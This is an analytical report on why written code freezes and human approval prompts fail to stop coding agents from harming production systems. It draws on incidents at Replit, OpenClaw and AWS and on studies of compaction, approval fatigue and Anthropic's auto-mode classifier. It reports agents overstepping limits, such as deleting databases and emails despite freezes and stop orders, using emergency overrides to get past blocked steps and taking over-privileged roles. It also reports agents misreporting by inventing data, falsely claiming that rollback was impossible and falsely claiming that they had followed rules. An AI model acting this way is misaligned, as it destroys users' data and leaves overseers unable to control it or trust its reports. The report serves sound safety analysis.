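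A freeze typed into a chat, such as "no changes until Monday", is only text that the model reads along with its task. It doesn't change the harness's permission settings. A freeze in a project's rules file works the same way.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file alongside a filter that blocked forbidden requests to an imitation web service. With the filter on, agents attempted such requests in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the filter blocked all five. Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice, but the experiment barely tests this. Five attempts are too few for a comparison, and because of a scripting error, the experiment never tested agents on the web service with the rules file but no filter.

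### The Replit incident

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts about Replit. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and by 17 July he found the service addictive. Replit's agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

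On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He then posted that it had deleted his entire database during a code freeze. When he questioned the agent, it agreed that it had acted without permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes its reply, which cites an instruction to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent put the loss at live records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

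The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because Replit's rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, did not cover databases. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation said that a rollback included database changes, as The Stack points out, so he could have checked the claim.

Lemkin kept using the service. On 20 July he wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted this. In a video he described another error, in which the agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people, and said he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to do this. The Register reports that remark after mentioning the fictional people, so its account doesn't establish that he had repeated the freeze instruction eleven times before the deletion.

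Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had started separating development databases from production ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

The published claims differ in who stands behind them:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| An agent working in development deleted data from the production database | Masad, for Replit |
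| Replit has backups and can restore a project with one click | Masad, for Replit |
| Lemkin had declared a freeze, and the agent broke it again on 20 July | Lemkin |
| The rollback recovered the data | Lemkin |
| The agent created 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin |
| The deletion affected 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent |
| The agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty | The agent |
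| Recovery was impossible | The agent, wrongly |

Masad also wrote that Replit had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear", according to Fortune. His statement acknowledges the complaint but doesn't confirm what Lemkin told the agent or when. The Stack reports that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

The agent's confession is poor evidence of why it broke the freeze. A model asked why it did something can give a plausible answer that has little to do with the actual cause, and this agent was wrong about the rollback in the same exchange. Lemkin's posts are therefore compatible with several explanations. The agent may not have recognized its command as a change, the freeze may have dropped out of its context, the task may have conflicted with the freeze, or the agent may have disregarded a rule that was still in its context. The section on incident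 reviews covers a controlled replication by researchers.

### Commands that don't look like changes

An agent can respect a freeze only if it recognizes which commands change something. Some commands that seem only to inspect or test can also destroy data. `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two database structures, can empty a database. Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test, a small automatic check of the code, without deleting a database. Masad's description also fits this explanation, because an agent that mistook the database for a development copy might not have expected the freeze to cover it.

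In some experiments, agents have also broken rules by running a forbidden command as a test or by mistake. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, had a language model sort 178 rule violations by cause. It attributed 37 of them (21%) to such tests or mistakes. The sample contained only tasks on which a model broke the rule when the researchers pressed it to finish, so the share may differ elsewhere.

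*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents violated limits on their working environment in up to 53% of system tasks, by installing software packages or running `git checkout`, which can switch a project to another version of its files. Agents might regard these steps as preparation, as a developer might. But the rate doesn't show whether the agents misjudged the commands or ignored the limits, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

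### Freezes that drop out of the context

The instruction to observe a freeze can also get lost during compaction, when the harness summarizes a long session. If the summary omits the instruction, the agent continues the task without it.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported such a case in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands, to tidy her email. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. For her real inbox, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but it started deleting emails. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Yue says the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

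AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes this explanation to Yue. It is plausible but covers only the start of the incident. A screenshot on Willison's blog shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and told the agent to stop twice more in the next two minutes, while it kept running commands. Compaction had not removed these messages, which she had just sent. The harness may not have passed them to the model until it finished its current work, or the model may have received them and continued. Yue had to run to her computer to stop the agent.

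Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reviewed an inbox with instructions not to act until told to. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), the harness compacted it. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion.

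The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30.

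Summaries of an agent's conversation seem especially likely to drop prohibitions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real Claude Code sessions and checked which ones the next summary kept. The summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, but only 6.2% of those about what to build. These percentages are rough because the categories are small. The researchers suggest that an agent can recover what it is building by rereading its files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation.

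Models differ widely in how many rules their summaries omit. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51. But the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

Emphasizing an instruction gives it limited protection against being lost in compaction. Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the conversations with several methods, mostly based on small open models. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0% with one method and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. Repeating it also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. They did not test capital letters, but these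 results give little reason to expect capitals to help much.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a summary of their context leaves out a rule. In one simulated task, the agent was supposed to prepare the rollback of a faulty release and wait for the release owner's approval. Agents went ahead without approval in none of the 25 runs where the summary kept this requirement, and in all 25 where it didn't. Across four such tasks, the rates were 0% with the requirement and 87% without it. The researchers removed the rules deliberately, so these figures don't measure how often compaction loses them, but they show that agents rarely assume they need approval when their context no longer mentions it.

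An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session governed by eight rules. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but in every trial it followed a rule to include an incident number. Gemma 4 31B followed the ban almost perfectly throughout.

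Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them easily. A model may take a ban on deleting databases more seriously than a ban on bullet points, so the result is limited evidence about freezes. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) has the same weakness because it tested a trivial standing instruction. In 1,650 coding sessions, agents followed the instruction less often as they wrote more code. The size of the rules file and the instruction's position in it made no detectable difference.

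### Freezes that block the task

A user who asks for a bug fix during a freeze has given the agent two conflicting instructions. Lee and colleagues built 97 workplace scenarios around conflicts like this. In each one, the agent could finish the job only by breaking a rule, and the person who could waive the rule was away. The correct response was to do part of the work, stop and report.

The researchers stated each rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of instructions to keep going and up to six automatic reminders. The table shows how often the 12 open models broke the rule. The last two columns cover tasks in which the agent could make a change using an emergency option that skipped an approval, a review or a change window (a period in which changes are allowed).

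| Where the rule appeared | All tasks, no pressure | All tasks, pressure | Change-control tasks, no pressure | Change-control tasks, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 50.9% |

The change-control tasks are the closest available test of a freeze. The models nearly always respected the rule when the user stated it, so a freeze typed into the chat seems far more effective than one posted on a company's internal website. Pressure also clearly increased violations, even though the reminders were marked as not coming from the user. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, when the agent had seen only the opening instructions to finish the job.

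Individual models varied widely around these averages. Under pressure, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the rules in documents, while GLM 5.3 broke 1.0%. The study included no proprietary models and only one harness, so a company that uses Claude Code or Codex can't estimate its own risk from the table.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports less encouraging results for some of those products. It tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. When a rule required the agent to refuse the work or hand it to a person, none of the agents complied. Quoting the prohibition word for word changed this only for GPT-5.5, which then refused in 10% of runs. Each agent had about 30 runs, so one that never refused in the test could still have a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%.

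The two studies may disagree because they differed in how much of the job an agent had to give up to obey. In Lee and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that kept the rule could usually still do part of the job, whereas in the other study an agent that refused a contribution had to give up the whole job. A change freeze can put an agent in either position. An agent asked for a report and a database update can still deliver the report, but one asked only for the update has to return with nothing done.

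Agents sometimes put a safeguard ahead of the task. Dhuri's rules file accidentally contained two rules that conflicted on the test tasks, one to do exactly what the task asked and one to add a particular safeguard. Three agents did what the task asked, but Codex added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

### Rules that the agent still has

Agents sometimes break a rule they have read, and the loss of an instruction can't explain these violations. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. A language model examined 98 of these cases, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

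In their written reasons, the agents mostly pointed to the freeze's conflict with the task, citing the user's goal in 83% of the examined violations. In 20% they assumed that the tool would block any wrong action, and in 23% they argued that the tool allowed the action. These reasons may not reflect what produced the command, but they suggest that declaring a freeze without enforcing it is dangerous, since an agent may assume that any command that works is allowed.

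In 52 of the 178 cases examined, the agent tried the normal procedure, found it blocked and used the emergency override instead. This was the most common route to a violation. One agent noted that the override was meant only for payments that a bank had returned, then used it to release a different payment.

It is harder to show that agents ignore rules that don't conflict with their task. The best evidence comes from another part of Ying and colleagues' study, in which the rules stayed in the context and the agent had a permitted way to finish. Agents still took a forbidden action in 9.33% of the 300 runs in which one was available, but in none of the 250 runs on ten other kinds of task. Agents therefore seem able to ignore a rule that is in their context and doesn't block the task, but this seems much less common than breaking a rule that has disappeared from their context.

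The second violation Lemkin reported is hard to blame on compaction if it came seconds after he complained about the freeze. But he complained in a public post, and it isn't clear whether he also repeated the freeze instruction to the agent. He didn't say what the agent changed, either.

### What a written freeze can do

A written freeze is worth having. A user should put it in the request itself, say which commands it covers, including tests and migrations, and tell the agent to stop and report if the freeze blocks the task. Repeating the freeze after compaction reduces the risk of losing it. The harness can also store such rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules from the user's messages and attach them to each new summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, and the agent's model then chose the permitted action in 93–96% of test questions.

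A written freeze is still not reliable enough to protect a production database. In change-control tasks under pressure, agents broke user-stated rules 1.8% of the time. If an agent broke a freeze at that rate, the chance of at least one violation over 50 tasks that conflict with the freeze would be about 60%, assuming the tasks are independent. The user also can't rely on the agent to report a violation. In Lee and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have followed the rule in 12 of 20 examined violations.

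An enforced freeze works whichever explanation is correct. If the agent's database login is read-only, the database will reject a delete command whether the agent thought it was in a test, lost the freeze instruction or chose to ignore it. The written instruction is still useful because it tells the agent why the command failed and to stop instead of looking for another credential.

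## Why human approval misses dangerous commands

A company that doesn't trust written rules can have a person approve an agent's commands before they run. Unlike a freeze, this lets work continue. Approval protects production only if the person can recognize a dangerous command and is still paying attention when one appears.

### What an approval prompt shows

An approval prompt usually shows the command the agent would run, and sometimes the file it would change. To judge the command, the reviewer needs to know what it would do, which system it would affect, whether the task requires it and whether anyone could undo it.

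The text of a command often omits the fact a person needs to decide whether to approve it. That person would have had to open the state file to judge `terraform destroy`, read Prisma's documentation to judge `prisma migrate diff`, and look up the volume's ID to judge the PocketOS request.

Some commands run a script whose contents the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information. Some reports involved both problems.

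Automated reviewers have the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested several on pairs of similar-looking commands. In each pair, only one command was dangerous, because of code the reviewer didn't see. Most reviewers treated both commands in a pair the same way. One that also received a report of each command's effects blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. The study didn't test people, but people are unlikely to do much better without the missing information.

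### How harmless prompts reduce attention

Someone who has approved a hundred harmless commands has learned that "approve" is almost always the right answer. Reading each prompt takes time and rarely changes the decision, and skipping it does no visible harm until a dangerous command arrives. Reviewers therefore tend to stop reading prompts carefully, which is called approval fatigue.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. People tend to describe their own habits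 favourably, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

### An example with 200 prompts a day

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one of those commands would damage production. Reading a prompt takes about 8 seconds. This estimate comes from an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where people handled 18 plainly worded requests in an average of 142 seconds. The other times in the table are assumptions.

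| What the person does | Prompts | Time per prompt | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | 200 | 2 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Reads every prompt | 200 | 8 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Checks what every command would affect | 200 | 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Checks only commands that nobody could undo | 5 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last row assumes that only five of the commands, including the dangerous one, are irreversible. No row includes the time a developer needs to return to other work after an interruption.

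Most teams probably see far fewer than one dangerous command a day. If one appeared every 20 working days, checking all 4,000 commands from that period would take about 33 hours. A company might gladly spend that time to protect its database, but the reviewer would find nothing wrong with 3,999 of the commands.

People who read the prompt can also make the wrong decision. Seven of the 18 requests in Yan's experiment went beyond the user's task, and participants who reviewed every request blocked 59.6% of those seven. Twelve of the 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, even though the request described the action plainly. The participants weren't software professionals and had nothing real to lose, so developers protecting their own systems might do better. On the other hand, unwanted actions were much more common in the experiment than they would normally be at work.

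### Anthropic's figures on approval

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

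The approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve prompts carelessly. In the example above, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.5% of prompts, because only one in 200 is dangerous. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does.

In an experiment described in the later post, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

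Testers may have paid less attention than they would on their own projects. If those who clicked fastest also saw the most prompts, they would make up more of the later results, which could explain part of the decline. Most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole problem. Some may not have read the prompts, and others may not have understood the command.

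Many users don't see the prompts at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### The automated check

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, gives most approval decisions to a classifier. Fixed rules let through low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing code inside the project. The classifier checks the rest with a quick filter that tends towards blocking, then gives anything flagged a slower review. It looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions but ignores the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.

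Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user authorized, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

At the reported rates, the check would raise about one false alarm a day in the example. If there were one dangerous command a day for 20 days, the check would miss three or four of them, while a person who performed like the testers would miss about 17. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers.

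In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. The check may therefore be weakest when agents are already likely to guess what the user wants.

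The engineering post lists incidents from Anthropic's internal log. Agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeager models but doesn't say how much damage the incidents caused.

The later post describes actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent tried to end processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full control of the cloud account. These cases show that the check can prevent serious mistakes, but they don't show how many it missed.

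Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic sells the product and produced most of this evidence. It advises people to still review high-stakes production changes themselves, but that is hard to do if the approval prompt for such a change looks like the hundred before it.

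### The developer survey

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed developers about how they review both an agent's code and its actions. The researchers recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and referrals, then used Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to reach people outside North America. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, 124 from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific. They discarded 251 because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast, and others because they were incomplete, duplicated or failed attention checks.

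The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully did little better at checking the agent's actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully checked all or most of the agent's code, 61% often let at least one type of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer can return to finished code, whereas approving an action means predicting an effect that may never appear in the code. For example, an agent can delete a production table without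 changing any of the program's code.

A developer who reads every destructive command but routinely approves web searches would count towards the 61%, so these figures don't mean that 61% of careful reviewers often approve deletions without close review. The researchers acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable. Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line views of code changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without close review.

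Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful. Of the 147 who were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness.

Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The association between the two remained after they adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, so frequent use probably isn't the full explanation. They also suggest that developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request. Anthropic's usage data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, provides some support for this. Experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of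 sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

A person watching an agent can interrupt and correct it if it writes the wrong code, but this is a poor defence against an irreversible command, as the GitLab deletion showed.

The survey can't show that awareness makes developers less careful. Each person answered it only once, so some may have learned about incidents after forming their approval habits, perhaps through a mistake of their own. Workload or the type of project could affect both awareness and approval. The answers are also self-reported, and people who tend to tick many boxes could produce part of the pattern. Still, the result suggests that warning developers about past incidents is unlikely to be enough.

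### Whether fewer questions would work better

There are good reasons not to rely on human approval. It slows work, people seem to pay less attention as prompts accumulate, and many turn the prompts off. The low rejection rate early in the tester sessions suggests that even a reviewer who has seen few prompts may miss a dangerous command.

The evidence comes mostly from frequent prompts, though, and people might pay more attention to a rare question about an irreversible action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. The information in the question probably matters too. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev stopped the agent because of a long list of new resources, but he did not stop it when a message named only the command.

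Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In one part of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the user. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for those who reviewed all 18. Another group set their own rules and received about 11 prompts on average. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who reviewed everything. But ten prompts in a few minutes is still frequent, and 18 is probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a single important prompt in a day of otherwise uninterrupted work.

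A useful approval prompt would probably show the name of the database, whether it is live, and the age of its last backup. The service that carries out the deletion is a good place to generate this prompt, because it has the details of what will be deleted and doesn't rely on the agent to notice a problem and ask. The answer has to come through a channel the agent can't access, or the agent could approve its own request. The section on incident reviews covers peer review at Amazon and a replication that tested user confirmation.

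A controlled trial could show whether people review commands better when asked to approve fewer of them. Researchers could randomly assign developers to approve either every command or only irreversible ones, and show half of each group a preview of each command's effects. They would plant the same simulated dangerous command in every group, then measure how often people caught it, how often they blocked harmless commands and how much time they spent. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether previews improve decisions and whether people review less closely as requests increase.

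The trial would have to run for weeks, because developers pay more attention to a new kind of prompt at first. If they still caught most of the planted commands at the end, a few well-placed prompts would be worth the interruption. If they missed as many as the group asked to approve every command, the number of prompts would be less of a problem than relying on people to judge commands at all.

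## What incident reviews found and how well their causes hold up

If reviewers misidentify the cause of an incident, the company may add approval prompts when it needed a narrower credential, and another agent can repeat the first one's mistake. Outsiders rarely see the full review, so they have to judge the cause from public statements, press reports and any explanation the agent gave.

### Which sources to trust

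Internal logs are the best evidence because they record instructions, commands and server responses as they happen. They show what an agent did but not why, and companies rarely publish them.

The next most reliable source is a review by the company that ran the system, since its engineers can read the logs. GitLab's account of its 2017 outage is convincing partly because the company admits that its backups had failed. Such reviews are probably more reliable about the order of events than about who or what was to blame, especially if the company also sells the agent.

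Victims know what they asked for and what they lost, but they see only their own side of the system. At PocketOS, Crane could describe the request that deleted his database but had to wait to learn from Railway whether a copy survived. A press report that only repeats a victim's account adds little, though reporters with inside sources sometimes learn what a company left out. The agent's own explanation is the weakest of these sources.

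Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used much the same order when they chose which reported incidents to rebuild as experiments. They first compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 records as written and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two records conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Language models had compiled the records from web searches, so some of the errors may have come from the models rather than the press.

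### Agents' confessions as evidence

The press quoted apologies written by the agents at Replit, PocketOS and Supabase. These apologies may not be reliable testimony about the cause, because the model generates them from the conversation. The conversation shows which commands ran but may not show why the model chose them, and after compaction it may not even include the commands.

The model's answer may also just repeat an explanation implied by the user's question, as when the user asks "why did you ignore the freeze?"

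Agents are unreliable even about what they did. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents left out or denied the harm in their final messages in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6 Luna. These were ordinary closing reports, so confessions made in response to an accusation may be more or less accurate. Investigators can still use a confession as a lead. If an agent writes that it took a token from a certain file, they can check the file and the log.

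### The AWS outage of December 2025

The cause of an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is still disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee described a second outage involving an AI tool and called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

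Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It called the event extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The event affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of the company's 39 regions.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the claims stand side by side:

| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon | Can both be true? |
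|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the outage? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A misconfigured role allowed too much | Yes, the agent chose an action that the role permitted |
| How serious was it? | It lasted 13 hours | It affected one service in one region | Yes, an outage can be long but narrow |
| Did a person control the agent? | Engineers let it work without intervention | Kiro asks for authorization by default | Yes, if this session didn't follow the default |
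| Did a second event affect AWS? | Yes | No, it happened elsewhere in Amazon | No, although both sides accept that a second event happened |

Amazon's post doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It calls the outage "brief" without saying how long it lasted, and "brief" is hard to reconcile with 13 hours.

The two explanations for the AWS outage reportedly caused by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, support each other, since both concern access permissions. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off its changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

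Amazon is right that any tool with the same role could have done the same damage. The role was therefore a cause, but the agent's decision may also have been one. If the newspaper's sources are right, either a narrower role or a different choice by Kiro would have prevented the outage. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* points out that AWS never released its internal report, so outsiders can't determine how much each contributed.

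Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to production. This fits Amazon's own explanation, since a second engineer might notice that a role permits too much. People also grant access less often than they approve commands, so they may review it more carefully. But the review would do little to stop a bad command from an agent that already has access, unless it covers commands too. Amazon hasn't described the procedure in enough detail to tell whether it does.

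Retellings have made the case even less clear. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* places both events in December, whereas The Verge dates only the Kiro outage to that month. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is more careful, stating that Kiro "reportedly" deleted part of the environment, including Amazon's denial and marking the date as approximate. However, its automatically assigned labels list AI as the main cause, so a researcher who counted only the labels would miss the dispute.

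### Amazon's engineering meeting in March 2026

Quinn (2026) reports in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon issued a second correction three weeks later, on 11 March, about its retail website. The site had suffered four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a document Amazon prepared for an engineering meeting on 10 March. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, also wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

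Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first assertions. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* had reported changes to code approval, but Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

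Amazon's count and the deleted line could both be accurate, because Amazon counted the outages of a single week, while the document described a pattern over several months. The deletion is weak evidence either way, since an editor might remove a line because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because Amazon itself says the engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. Its claim that its systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far is more convincing. Under either explanation, a person made the change, so the incident isn't evidence about agents that act on production themselves.

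### The Swedish television deletion

In October 2026, the Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show. The article relied on the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the agent had access to the production server. A backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the makers had to edit the whole season again.

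The same article reports that TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, had investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the two cases that conflicted with their sources.

TV4's phrase is vague. It could mean that a person deleted the files or that a person gave an agent access it shouldn't have had, which would resemble the AWS case. The broadcaster may also have preferred one explanation to the other. But its investigation is the only named source on the cause, and it contradicts the headline. Nobody disputes that the backup failed, but until better evidence appears, the deletion shouldn't count as an agent failure.

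### What the incident collections count

Several research groups have collected incidents to look for patterns. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate records for *The Agent Incident Registry* and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

Most of the records (285) describe weaknesses that researchers or companies disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, rather than accidents. Only five of those 285 involved real harm. Across the whole registry, someone suffered a real consequence in 184 cases (38%).

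The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused harm. Some involve physical machines rather than language models. A generative AI system took the action itself in only 38 of the 92, and 34 of those caused real harm, according to a breakdown in the paper's appendix.

These records contain little about causes. The sources for 390 of the 487 cases have no information on how the safeguards performed, and every record lists the access the agent's tools had as "unknown". The registry therefore can't show how often excessive privilege contributed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the employer an interest in how they selected and labelled the cases.

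*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) looked for less publicized failures in 16,586 issues that users had posted on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and people confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 (60%) as high or critical in severity. Destructive operations appeared in 134 of the failures, and over 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration.

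In one issue, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service and told it to add code without changing anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then claimed to have reverted the change. It also added a software library without checking that the service could run it. The service crashed, and the developer had to do an emergency rollback.

Cases like this rarely reach the news, so the study covers incidents that press-based collections miss. The evidence for each one is weaker, though, because it is usually an annoyed user's description. The severity scale is also broad, with "critical" covering both $2,400 in wasted cloud fees and the deletion of thousands of lines of working code.

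### Why reported cases give no incident rate

Of the 16,586 posted issues, 547 (3.3%) describe a safety failure. This is not the rate at which agents fail, because people post an issue when something has gone wrong, and the count excludes the millions of uneventful tasks.

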